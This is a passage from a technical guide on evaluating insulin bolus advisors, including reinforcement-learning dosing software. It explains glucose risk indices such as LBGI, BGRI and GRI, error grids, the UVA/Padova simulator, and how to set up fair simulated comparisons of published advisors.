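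### Why averages miss lows

Glucose meters read from about 20 to 600 mg/dL. Hypoglycaemia covers only 50 mg/dL of that range (20 to 70), while hyperglycaemia covers 420 (180 to 600). High readings can therefore shift an average much more than low ones. For example, one reading of 300 mg/dL and three of 50 average 112.5, slightly above a target of 110.

The standard deviation has the same fault. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, advises against using it for glucose data because high readings dominate it and low ones barely affect it.

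*Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data* (Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues, 2000) compared two groups of adults with type 1 diabetes. In the previous year, 43 of the 96 adults had had at least two severe lows (lows that needed someone else's help), and the other 53 had had none. Yet the two groups did not differ in average glucose, in the standard deviation of their readings or in HbA1c.

### The risk function

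Kovatchev and colleagues' solution was to stretch the low end of the scale and compress the high end, so that lows and highs take up equal room. They began with the expression (ln G)^α − β, where G is glucose and ln is the natural logarithm, and chose α and β to meet two conditions. The ends of the meter's range, 20 and 600 mg/dL, had to land at equal distances on either side of zero, and so did the ends of the target range, 70 and 180 mg/dL. Together the conditions give:

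(ln 600)^α + (ln 20)^α = (ln 180)^α + (ln 70)^α = 2β

The positive solution is α = 1.084, which makes β = 5.381. A multiplier of 1.509 then puts the ends of the scale at plus and minus √10, so that squaring the result and multiplying by 10 gives a risk score from 0 to 100:

f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

r(G) = 10 × f(G)²

For a reading of 50 mg/dL, ln 50 is 3.912, and raising that to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives f = −1.50. The risk score is therefore 10 × 1.50² = 22.5. The score is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and rises in both directions:

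| Low reading | Risk score r | High reading with about the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 mg/dL | 4.0 | 158 mg/dL |
| 70 mg/dL | 7.8 | 180 mg/dL |
| 60 mg/dL | 13.6 | 210 mg/dL |
| 54 mg/dL | 18.5 | 232 mg/dL |
| 50 mg/dL | 22.5 | 250 mg/dL |
| 40 mg/dL | 36.4 | 311 mg/dL |

The right-hand column shows the function's main weakness. An hour at 40 mg/dL gets the same score as an hour at 311, although the first is far more dangerous. Equal risk at 70 and 180 mg/dL is one of the two conditions that Kovatchev and colleagues started from. They chose it because 70 to 180 was the accepted target range, and they did not use injury data to set it. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* incorrectly presents this condition as a result of the modelling.

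The formula is also easy to get wrong in code. Some papers write "log" for the natural logarithm, and a programmer who uses base 10 will score every reading as a low. Readings in mmol/L need different constants (1.794, 1.026 and 1.861 in place of 1.509, 1.084 and 5.381). The equations for the indices in Kovatchev's 2012 review square r a second time, which would raise the score for 40 mg/dL from 36 to more than 1,300. An evaluator can catch all three errors by checking that 112.5 mg/dL scores zero and 50 mg/dL scores 22.5.

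### From single readings to LBGI, HBGI and BGRI

The low blood glucose index (LBGI) and the high blood glucose index (HBGI) average these scores over a trace of n readings:

LBGI = (sum of r for readings below 112.5 mg/dL) ÷ n

HBGI = (sum of r for readings above 112.5 mg/dL) ÷ n

The low and high blood glucose indices both divide by the total number of readings, so they can be added to give the blood glucose risk index (BGRI). *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses the BGRI to judge a reinforcement-learning controller. Some tests on recorded data use it to measure regret, the extra risk from a dose compared with the best one available.

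Suppose two people eat the same lunch and record their glucose every half hour:

- Person A: 110, 150, 200, 200, 150, 140, 120, 120, 110, 110 mg/dL
- Person B: 110, 140, 150, 140, 120, 100, 80, 50, 40, 80 mg/dL

| Measure | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 80% | 80% |
| Average glucose | 141 mg/dL | 101 mg/dL |
| LBGI | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| HBGI | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| BGRI | 3.1 | 7.4 |

Time in range doesn't distinguish A's lunch from B's, and average glucose looks better for B, who needed urgent treatment. LBGI clearly shows B's low. BGRI also rates A's lunch as safer, but by a smaller margin than LBGI, because it includes the risk from A's mild high.

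LBGI works well here because the trace is short. Over two weeks, a CGM that reports every five minutes produces 4,032 readings. Suppose a third person spends one hour at 40 mg/dL after a dinner bolus and the other 335 hours at 120 mg/dL. The LBGI is 12 × 36.4 ÷ 4,032 = 0.11, because only the 12 low readings add to it. Time in range is 99.7%. Both scores are excellent, even though the person may have needed an ambulance during the low. Calculated over only the five hours after dinner, the LBGI is 7.3.

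A long average also can't show what kind of lows produced it, since a high LBGI can reflect many mild lows, a few serious ones or a mixture, as *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* points out. Even readings in the target range can contribute. Nine hours at 80 mg/dL add as much to the two-week LBGI as the hour at 40, and a person who stayed at 80 all the time would have an LBGI of 4.0 without ever being low.

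### The risk bands and the evidence for them

Researchers sort LBGI and HBGI into bands:

| Risk | LBGI | HBGI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | up to 1.1 | |
| Low | 1.1 to 2.5 | below 4.5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 5 | 4.5 to 9 |
| High | above 5 | above 9 |

The LBGI bands have some support from a study by Kovatchev and colleagues, in which 96 adults took an average of 135 finger-prick readings each over a month, then kept a diary of lows for six months. Combining the cells of the results table gives an average of 0.4 severe lows per person for those with an LBGI below 2.5, 2.3 for those between 2.5 and 5, and 5.2 for those above 5. LBGI, two measures of how fast the risk changed, and the person's history of severe lows together accounted for 46% of the variation in later severe lows. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, known variables, including HbA1c, had accounted for only about 7%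 to 8%.

That is a strong result for such a simple formula, but part of it comes from the person's history, which is a good predictor by itself. Kovatchev and colleagues also deliberately recruited people with repeated severe lows, which makes the groups easier to tell apart than they would be in an ordinary clinic. They wrote that the limits needed further research before clinicians could rely on them.

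The HBGI bands have weaker support. The cut-offs of 4.5 and 9 are the points where the slope between HBGI and HbA1c changed in the same 96 people. HBGI's correlation with HbA1c was 0.7, no better than that of average glucose, and its correlation with average glucose was 0.98. HBGI therefore adds little information beyond average glucose, and its advantage is that it shares a scale with LBGI.

Evaluators now mostly compute both indices from CGM data or simulations, where the bands may not mean the same thing as they do for finger-prick readings. People often test when they feel low, so finger-prick readings can overrepresent lows, while a CGM samples evenly through the day and night. Severe lows also depend on whether the person notices the fall and eats, so a simulated LBGI of 3 doesn't mean that 2.3 severe lows will follow. A change in LBGI can still be informative. *Clinical performance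 of Hedia Diabetes Assistant bolus calculator for diabetes management* (Pedersen, Østerskov and colleagues, 2025) used this change as its primary endpoint in app users whose average LBGI was already in the minimal band.

### Consensus targets and the Glycemia Risk Index

Clinicians more often judge a CGM trace by the time spent at each level. The consensus targets match the American Diabetes Association's goals listed earlier. They limit time below 70 mg/dL to 4%, an average of 58 minutes a day, and time below 54 mg/dL to 1%, about three hours in two weeks. The person who spent one hour at 40 mg/dL is well within both limits.

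These targets protect people only when an evaluator checks all of them. Papers often lead with time in range, which barely reflects lows. *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia* (Klonoff, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 225 two-week traces from adults who used insulin. Time in range had a correlation of 0.01 with time below 70 mg/dL and −0.91 with time above 250 mg/dL. An improvement in time in range therefore usually means fewer highs, but lows may have become more or less frequent.

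Klonoff and colleagues developed the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) to put both dangers into one number. They asked 330 clinicians with long experience of CGM data to rank the traces from best to worst, five at a time and with no further instructions. Each trace received 22 rankings. The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted them:

GRI = 3.0 × (% below 54) + 2.4 × (% from 54 to 69) + 1.6 × (% above 250) + 0.8 × (% from 181 to 250)

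The GRI runs from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and its scores correlate with the clinicians' rankings at 0.95. A trace exactly at every consensus limit has 1% of readings below 54 mg/dL, 3% from 54 to 69, 5% above 250 and 20% from 181 to 250. Its GRI is 3.0 + 7.2 + 8.0 + 16.0 = 34.2, which is in the second-best of Klonoff and colleagues' five zones. For the two lunches above, the GRI is 16 for person A and 60 for person B.

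The GRI's weights come from experienced clinicians, who treated a minute from 54 to 69 mg/dL as three times as bad as a minute from 181 to 250, and a minute below 54 as nearly twice as bad as one above 250. The BGRI, by contrast, gives 70 and 180 mg/dL the same risk score. But the GRI reflects clinicians' judgment of a glucose trace, and Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established how well it predicts long-term complications. The GRI also scores a low at 3 am the same as one at lunch.

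*Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* explains that the GRI changes in steps, whereas LBGI changes smoothly. When a reading falls from 54 to 53 mg/dL, its GRI weight jumps from 2.4 to 3.0. If it falls further to 30 mg/dL, the GRI weight stays at 3.0, but the LBGI score rises from 19 to 59. This is a reason to report LBGI, even where the GRI is available, for an advisor whose errors could be large.

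*Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, a 2026 analysis of the GOLD trial, found the GRI more sensitive than time in range to certain effects of treatment. The participants spent relatively little time with low glucose at the start, so the trial was a limited test of how well the GRI detects changes in low glucose.

### One choice of dose, four verdicts

The earlier reinforcement-learning example shows how much the choice of risk measure matters. The meal had a 20% chance of containing 45 g of carbohydrate, a 50% chance of 60 g and a 30% chance of 75 g. For these amounts, glucose ended at 88, 155 or 223 mg/dL, respectively, after 5 U of insulin, and at 43, 110 or 178 mg/dL after 6 U.

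The table treats those chances as shares of time. It also includes the Magni risk function, an alternative given in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*:

Magni risk = 10 × {3.35506 × [(ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

The Magni function assigns zero risk to a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL and penalizes low glucose far more heavily than high glucose. The risk score is 22 at 70 mg/dL but only 3 at 180 mg/dL.

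| Measure | 5 U | 6 U | Better dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 70% | 80% | 6 U |
| BGRI | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5 U |
| GRI | 24 | 60 | 5 U |
| Average Magni risk | 5.3 | 15.4 | 5 U |

A dose of 6 U scores better on time in range, even though it sends glucose to 43 mg/dL at one meal in five. A dose of 5 U scores slightly better on BGRI. If the chance of the 45 g meal were 15% and the chance of the 60 g meal 55%, BGRI would be 7.2 for 5 U and 7.0 for 6 U. An advisor that minimises BGRI would then recommend 6 U, which would send glucose to 43 mg/dL at about one meal in seven. The 5 U dose would still score much better on the GRI and the Magni function.

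BGRI is a poor choice as the only safety score. Its low- and high-glucose components are more useful when reported separately, since the LBGI rises from 0.4 for a 5 U dose to 6.3 for 6 U. Evaluators should also check which function a paper uses as its "risk index", because Magni and BGRI values are not comparable.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) train dosing software in a simulator and penalise low glucose more heavily than high glucose. They score the glucose predicted over the next two hours as well as the current reading, so that stacked doses count against the software before they cause a low.

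Unlike time in range, LBGI ignores high glucose. An advisor that never recommended any insulin would keep glucose high and still get a perfect LBGI. An evaluator therefore has to read LBGI alongside HBGI or the time above 250 mg/dL.

### Counting episodes

None of these measures counts separate lows. A single hour below 54 mg/dL adds the same time below range as four 15-minute lows, though the long low may be more dangerous and the four short ones may disrupt the day more. *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2* (Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the rate of episodes alongside time below range.

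Counting low-glucose episodes requires a rule for when each one begins and ends. A common rule starts an episode after 15 minutes below the threshold and ends it after 15 minutes at or above 70 mg/dL. Other groups require 20 minutes. Koutroukas and colleagues compared the two rules in 599 people with type 1 or insulin-treated type 2 diabetes, who wore a CGM for ten weeks without seeing its readings. With the 15-minute rule, they counted 1.37 episodes a week below 54 mg/dL, 27% more than the 1.08 they counted with the 20-minute rule. Moving the upper threshold from 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) to 3.8 mmol/L made no significant difference.

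An advisor tested with the 20-minute rule could therefore seem about a fifth safer than an identical one tested with the 15-minute rule. Comparisons between two papers are unreliable unless both state the threshold, the minimum duration and the rule for ending an episode.

Williams and colleagues warn that CGMs are often less accurate when glucose is low, and pressure on the sensor during sleep can produce a false low. These errors largely cancel when two advisors are compared using the same sensor, but they can distort comparisons across trials that used different sensors. Time below range also doesn't show that the same glucose trace can be much riskier for one person than another. Koutroukas and colleagues cite a French study in which more time below range raised the risk of severe lows only in people with impaired awareness of lows.

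### What error grids grade

Papers on learning advisors often include an error grid, and readers can mistake a good result on it for evidence of safe dosing. The best-known version, the Clarke error grid from 1987, plots each estimated glucose value against the true one and sorts the pairs into five zones by the likely effect on treatment:

| Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The estimate is within 20% of the true value, or both are below 70 mg/dL |
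| B | The error is larger but would lead to harmless treatment or none |
| C | The person would correct a glucose level that needed no correction |
| D | The estimate misses a low or high that needs treatment |
| E | The estimate mistakes a low for a high, or the reverse |

If the true glucose is 60 mg/dL, an estimate of 150 falls in zone D and an estimate of 250 in zone E, because the person might take insulin while low. Accounting for such treatment errors makes the grid more useful than an average error for judging a sensor. The grid can also score forecasts by comparing the predicted glucose with the glucose that later occurred.

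A dose for a real meal has no such true value to plot. The grid also leaves out the carbohydrate, the insulin on board and the person's settings, so it would not show a 20 g overcount of carbohydrate, which made a 90 mg/dL difference in glucose in the earlier example.

Even a reading in zone A can lead to a harmful dose. Suppose true glucose is 200 mg/dL and the sensor shows 240, an error of 20%. With a target of 110 and a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit, the standard formula recommends 2.9 U instead of 2 U. The extra insulin lowers glucose to 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, instead of 110.

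A forecast can also be accurate when the dose is unsafe. If software recommends 6 U and correctly predicts that glucose will fall to 45 mg/dL, the forecast is in zone A, the grid's best rating, even though the person has a dangerous low.

### The minimum to report

An evaluation should first link low glucose to the doses that preceded it. For each recommended bolus, the evaluator can record the lowest glucose over the next five hours and whether it fell below 70 and below 54 mg/dL. *The Impact of Two Different Insulin Dose Calculation Methods on Postprandial Glycemia*, a 2025 randomised study in children, tracked glucose in this way for five hours after each test meal and also recorded the time to the lowest reading. The record should include any carbohydrate taken to treat a low and any later bolus, because both change the lowest reading.

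Evaluators should report results for the worst-affected person as well as the group average. If 99 people have an LBGI of 0.5 and one has an LBGI of 15, the average is 0.65, which is in the minimal band. Reporting the highest individual LBGI, the lowest glucose anyone reached and the number of people above each risk limit would reveal the high-risk person hidden by the average. In a large group, the worst value may come from a sensor fault, so the evaluator should check that person's glucose trace before drawing a conclusion.

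Alongside these figures, a study should report the number of episodes per person-week below 70 mg/dL and below 54 mg/dL, and state what counts as an episode. Severe lows need a separate count because they are defined by whether the person needed help, which a CGM can't record. The study should also report time above 250 mg/dL next to the lows, because an advisor can avoid lows by giving too little insulin.

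Each of these numbers needs a margin of error, even a count of zero. When an evaluator sees no events in n independent meals, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. Seeing no lows below 54 mg/dL in 300 meals is compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 11 such lows a year for a person who takes three meal boluses a day. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 meals without a low, or 100 people for ten days. Even that is optimistic, because meals eaten by the same person are not independent. If an advisor's settings are wrong for one person in 50, studying the same 20 people for ten more days may never reveal the problem, but recruiting more people might.

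## Testing on simulated patients

Developers can test an advisor on virtual patients, where an overdose harms nobody, before anyone injects a dose it recommends. They usually use the UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova.

### How the simulator works

The simulator uses 13 equations to calculate how glucose and insulin change over time. Each virtual patient is a set of more than 30 parameters for those equations, such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly insulin acts. Noaro gives a simplified version that shows the main steps.

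Carbohydrate passes through three compartments: solid food in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, and the small intestine. Each one empties at a rate proportional to what it holds:

Change in solid food = carbohydrate eaten − a × solid food

Change in liquid = a × solid food − a × liquid

Change in intestine = a × liquid − b × intestine

Glucose entering the blood = 0.9 × b × intestine

The constants a and b differ between patients. The delay they create greatly reduces the rise in blood glucose after a meal. If a 70 kg person absorbed a 60 g meal all at once, 54 g of glucose would enter a volume of about 102 dL and raise blood glucose by about 530 mg/dL. Because absorption takes hours, insulin has time to clear the glucose as it arrives.

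Injected insulin also moves in steps. After an eight-minute delay, it enters a compartment under the skin where its molecules are clumped together, then one where they have separated, and then the blood. Insulin in the blood has a half-life of only about five and a half minutes, so a bolus lasts for hours mainly because it leaves the skin slowly. Another equation delays the effect that insulin in the blood has on glucose.

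The last step combines meal and insulin. With G for glucose and B for the patient's resting level:

Change in G = glucose from the meal + s × (B − G) − ρ × insulin action × G

The constant s represents the return of glucose towards its resting level without any extra insulin. "Insulin action" covers both of insulin's effects, moving glucose into the tissues and reducing the liver's glucose output. The full simulator treats the two effects separately and also models glucose lost in urine, as Breton, Kovatchev and colleagues describe in a patent application filed in 2014.

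The factor ρ increases insulin's effect when glucose is low. It equals 1 at the patient's resting glucose level and, for a patient who rests at 120 mg/dL, rises to about 3.6 at 60 mg/dL. The same amount of insulin then removes glucose 1.8 times as fast at 60 mg/dL as at 120 mg/dL. Without ρ, it would remove glucose half as fast at 60 mg/dL as at 120 mg/dL, and simulated overdoses would look milder.

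Finally, the simulator produces a CGM reading. The sensor sits in the fluid under the skin, where glucose lags behind blood glucose with a time constant of 7 minutes in the simplified version. If blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads about 14 mg/dL too high. The full simulator also adds random sensor error and errors in the pump's delivery.

### What the FDA accepted

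According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control (automated insulin delivery). A developer could therefore prepare for a first human study without animal trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the accepted uses more broadly as certain insulin treatments, such as artificial pancreas systems, insulin analogues and glucose sensors. Neither description mentions software that advises people on their own injections.

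The acceptance doesn't certify algorithms that developers run on the simulator or let simulated results replace a trial in people. Kovatchev, one of the simulator's creators, warned in 2012 that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. Kovatchev sees simulation as a way to test extreme situations and stability, and to rule out poor designs. It is fast, since a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds to simulate. It also covers events that are too rare or dangerous to stage with volunteers, such as the sensor dropouts and large calibration errors that *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists as reasons to simulate.

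Most evidence that virtual patients resemble real ones concerns groups. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, report that their version reproduces the variation in glucose over a day seen in clinical data, including the rise at night. In a conference abstract, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli noted that the simulator represented the population of a clinical trial but that nobody had yet fitted it to data from people with type 1 diabetes. They proposed a way to do so, using data from 47 people with three 23-hour sessions each. A test of a bolus advisor depends on simulating correctly how far one extra unit of insulin lowers glucose in a particular person, and a simulator can get this wrong even when it matches a group's average and spread.

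### Versions and copies

The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, so a safety test on it may show too few lows. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2013 version, which strengthened insulin's effect at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Neither version varied insulin sensitivity over the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal therefore gave the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. The 2018 version, which some papers call S2017, added new models of sensor error and daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, including the dawn phenomenon (a rise in glucose in the early morning).

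The research simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The licensed version 3.2 has only ten in each age group, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* reports 11 per group, perhaps because it includes an average patient for each, and notes that this version, too, leaves out the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity.

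Many researchers use simglucose, a free version written in Python, because the proprietary version requires an algorithm to be a block in MATLAB's Simulink software, according to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*. But simglucose implements the 2008 equations, so it lacks the later correction to how the simulator models low blood glucose. The FDA's acceptance of the original simulator also doesn't extend to a rewritten copy, though papers often fail to distinguish the two. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from 2026, tests its algorithm on simglucose and cites the FDA's approval of the original as evidence of reliability. An evaluator should ask which version a study used, which simulated patients it included, and what the researchers changed.

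The UVA/Padova simulator also leaves out physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes. A developer who wants to test doses taken before or after exercise needs a different simulator.

### Setting up a fair test

Published tests show how much the set-up affects the result. Sun and colleagues tested ABBA, the actor-critic advisor that adjusts settings daily, on virtual pump users and later on virtual patients who inject insulin. Noaro tested the deep Q-learning calculator, which raises or lowers the standard dose by up to 25%. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested safe Bayesian optimisation.

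Two other advisors use less information about the meal. Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020), in *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that uses only the glucose level before a meal and which meal of the day it is. Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, built one for automated pumps. It needs no carbohydrate count and can also dose for meals the user doesn't announce, which a separate program detects from the glucose trace.

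| Advisor | Virtual adults | Length of test | Main meals | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, pump | 100 | 90 days | 40 to 90 g | The same patients' first week, on standard treatment |
| ABBA, injections | 10 | 1 week | 50 to 80 g | The same patients' first week, with settings up to 10% wrong |
| Deep Q-learning | 50 | 60 days | 19 to 140 g | Standard calculator |
| Q-learning by meal | 3 | 45 days | Same every day | Standard formula, tuned to each patient |
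| No carbohydrate count | 67 | 14 days | 30 to 80 g | Standard calculator with miscounted meals |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 21 days | Random sizes | No results reported |

The evaluator should choose the virtual patients before running anything, and keep all of them. Ten adults are too few to reveal a rare failure. If an advisor overdoses one patient in 50, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of including no such patient, compared with 13% for a random sample of 100. The test should include virtual children if children will use the product. Cobelli (2022) presented daily insulin figures ranging from 17.6 U in one virtual child to 98.4 U in one virtual adult, so a 1 U error is about 6% of the child's daily insulin and 1% of the adult's.

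Excluding difficult patients can make an advisor look much better than it is. Ahmad and colleagues started with 68 virtual adults and removed one because training failed. In the injection study, Sun and colleagues excluded a 46 kg adult in whom a 10% increase in insulin caused an extreme reaction. That reaction happened on the standard calculator, so the exclusion may not have favoured ABBA, but the study can't show how ABBA would treat someone so sensitive to insulin. An evaluator should count a patient for whom training fails as a failure of the advisor.

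A test also has to be long enough for small changes in the settings to add up. ABBA took about two weeks to settle in the pump study, so a one-week test would mostly show its learning period. Leaving out that period also makes an advisor look better than it would be for a real user, who has to go through it. Studies should therefore report results for the first weeks and the later weeks separately.

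Regular meals make dosing easier, especially for an advisor that doesn't use the carbohydrate count. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, dinner always contained 60 to 80 g of carbohydrate. A fixed dose suited to 70 g would never be off by the equivalent of more than 10 g, or 45 mg/dL for the person in the earlier example. Noaro's dinners ranged from 28 to 140 g, so a fixed dose for the midpoint could be off by the equivalent of 56 g, or about 250 mg/dL. Logé and colleagues used fixed meals, which are easier still. Their advisor would give the usual dinner dose even if the person ate half the usual dinner. For more realistic variation, an evaluator can use the models of meal size and timing from *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (2020), which Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino built into a simulator of patients' decisions.

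People also miscount the carbohydrates they eat, so simulations that use exact counts make any advisor that relies on them look better than it would in real use. Sun and colleagues let the entered carbohydrate differ from the true amount by up to 50%, with every error in that range equally likely. The average error was therefore 25%, slightly more than the roughly 20% that Ahmad and colleagues cite for adults. Random errors are still a milder test than the constant undercounting described earlier.

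A simulator should vary insulin sensitivity between days and within each day. In the ABBA pump study, sensitivity varied by up to 25% between days and halved in the early morning, but Sun and colleagues held it constant for the final eight days. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 1.3% in week 13 to 0.4% in week 14, and time above 180 mg/dL fell from 12.8% to 9.8%. ABBA had settled long before, so most of that improvement probably came from holding sensitivity constant. Comparing week 14 with week 1, when sensitivity still varied, would wrongly attribute the effect of this change to ABBA.

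Sensor error matters most for advisors that respond to the glucose trend. If glucose is steady but one reading is 5 mg/dL too low and the next, five minutes later, is 5 mg/dL too high, glucose seems to be rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. An advisor that follows the trend would add insulin unnecessarily. CGMs smooth their readings, which reduces the problem, but a simulation without sensor noise leaves it out entirely.

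The virtual patients used for training should not be reused for testing, because an advisor can fit itself to their particular parameters. Logé and colleagues trained on about eight years of simulated meals with random doses for each adult, then tested on the same adults. They acknowledge that nobody could collect such data from a real person. Ahmad and colleagues simulated 1,500 days of random doses for each patient before training. Noaro separated the patients better, using a method that follows the two-step training in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020). It learned general rules from 50 virtual adults and then adjusted them to 50 others. But the adjustment took 180 simulated days per patient, followed by 60 days of testing. The results therefore describe a user's seventh and eighth months, and the first week could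 be much worse. Testing the advisor on new patients requires a run without this adjustment.

The comparator should treat the same virtual patients as the advisor, with the same meals and the same random errors. Noaro did this by fixing the random number sequence for each patient. The comparator's settings should be as good as an attentive clinic could make them. If the advisor gets 180 days to adapt, the comparator should get a clinician's usual adjustments over the same period. A standard calculator with every dose cut by 10% is a useful second comparator. If it prevents as many lows as the advisor for the same rise in highs, the advisor's learning has added little.

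Last, the evaluator should write down the outcomes before the first run, starting from the minimum set described earlier. With a dozen measures to choose from afterwards, a developer can nearly always find one that improved. The evaluator should also set the rule for treating lows in advance. Noaro gave the virtual patients no correction boluses, and no carbohydrate when they went low, so that nothing would mask the effect of each meal dose. This is reasonable for comparing two advisors, but withholding carbohydrate makes lows last longer than they would in people who eat when they feel one coming.

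### What the tests found

Each cell shows the comparator's result first and the advisor's second. The ABBA figures are averages across patients, and those for deep Q-learning and the advisor with no carbohydrate count are medians.

| Test | Below 70 mg/dL | 70 to 180 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, pump with CGM, week 13 | 4.0% → 1.3% | 89.9% → 85.9% | 6.1% → 12.8% |
| Deep Q-learning | 8.8% → 4.2% | 68.4% → 70.1% | 22.2% → 23.5% |
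| Q-learning by meal, adult 1 | 7% → 0% | 74% → 84% | 19% → 16% |
| Q-learning by meal, adult 2 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Q-learning by meal, adult 3 | 8% → 0% | 53% → 55% | 39% → 45% |
| No carbohydrate count, meals announced | 0.1% → 0.0% | 76.2% → 75.7% | 21.1% → 21.4% |
| No carbohydrate count, meals unannounced | 0.1% → 0.9% | 76.2% → 71.2% | 21.1% → 26.7% |

Most of these advisors reduced lows, and several did so by allowing more highs. ABBA cut time below 70 mg/dL by about 39 minutes a day and added about 96 minutes above 180. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile, since almost none of the extra time was above 300 mg/dL. ABBA's result is also one of the more convincing, because the comparator used the simulator's own settings and already kept glucose in range 90% of the time. With only four finger-prick readings a day, ABBA reduced lows further, to 0.7%, but time in range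 fell to 84.2%.

The trade-off was worse for adult 3 in Logé and colleagues' study, whose time above 350 mg/dL rose from 4% to 6%. The advisor mainly learned to give less insulin at dinner, which prevented lows at night. It also recommended less insulin at lunch for adults 1 and 2 when glucose rose above 300 mg/dL, although they would need more. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training data at such high levels. The averages don't show the fault because glucose seldom rose that high in the test runs. An evaluator would find it only by checking the recommended dose across the whole range of glucose.

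Noaro's learning calculator halved the median time below 70 mg/dL without a significant rise in highs. Total insulin stayed about the same, so it didn't achieve this just by giving less. The benefit went mostly to patients with many lows. A quarter of the virtual patients spent at least 12.4% of their time low on the standard calculator, compared with at least 8.2% on the learning one. The quarter with the fewest lows barely changed, from at most 2.9% to at most 2.7%. Even on the learning calculator, a quarter of the patients were low for about two hours a day or more, which is twice the consensus limit.

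When meals were unannounced, Ahmad and colleagues' calculator did worse than the standard one on every range in the table. The doses came late because the program took about 35 minutes to detect a meal, and it missed about 40% of breakfasts. It also detected dinners that never happened, about 2.4 per patient over two weeks, and the researchers linked eight lows to them. Half of the patients had a sensor reading of 43 mg/dL or lower at some point in the two weeks, compared with 67 mg/dL for the standard calculator, even though the average time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9%, within the 4% limit. The researchers conclude that the late doses carried no risk of severe lows, which is hard to reconcile with those readings.

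Krishnamoorthy and Doyle reported lows patient by patient, which more studies should do. Across 630 meals, glucose in their ten virtual adults fell just below 70 mg/dL five times and never below 54. All five lows were in two patients, subject 2 on three days and subject 10 on two. Pooling the patients gives a rate of 0.8% of meals, which hides that subject 2 had a low on one day in seven. With only ten patients, finding none below 54 mg/dL is still compatible, at the 95% limit, with about one patient in four having such a low. The same method worked on 50 virtual patients from a different simulator, so the result is less likely to depend on one set of equations. There was no comparator, so the results don't show whether a standard calculator would have caused more lows or fewer.

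### When the comparator has the wrong settings

The ABBA injection study shows how a weak comparator inflates a result. The simulator supplies near-ideal settings for each virtual patient. Sun and colleagues changed the basal insulin and the boluses by 10% to imitate a clinician's errors. They ran the standard calculator with those settings for a week, then let ABBA adjust them for a week.

| Starting insulin | Below 70 mg/dL | 70 to 180 mg/dL |
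|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 0.9% → 0.7% | 73.5% → 83.9% |
| 10% too high | 13.4% → 2.5% | 76.8% → 91.7% |
| Up to 10% wrong either way | 13.0% → 2.4% | 76.9% → 91.7% |

A rule that simply cut all insulin by 10% would probably have produced about the same large safety gain in the middle row without learning anything, because it would have brought insulin to 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the ideal amount. The same rule would have made the first row worse by lowering insulin to 81% of the ideal. ABBA improved both rows, so it can correct an error in either direction. The study doesn't show that ABBA beats a calculator with good settings, because it has no such arm. The last row is odd because errors in both directions should give a result between the other two, yet lows were almost as common as when every patient got too much insulin. With only ten patients, the random errors may have fallen mostly on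 the high side.

A comparator can be unintentionally weak. In Noaro's test, the median patient on the standard calculator spent 8.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, about two hours a day, partly because the virtual patients never treated their lows. A clinician who saw that trace would reduce the insulin, which would remove some of the learning calculator's advantage. An evaluator could estimate how much of the advantage is real by retuning the standard calculator to meet the 4% limit on time below 70 mg/dL and repeating the comparison.

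### When neither arm has a low

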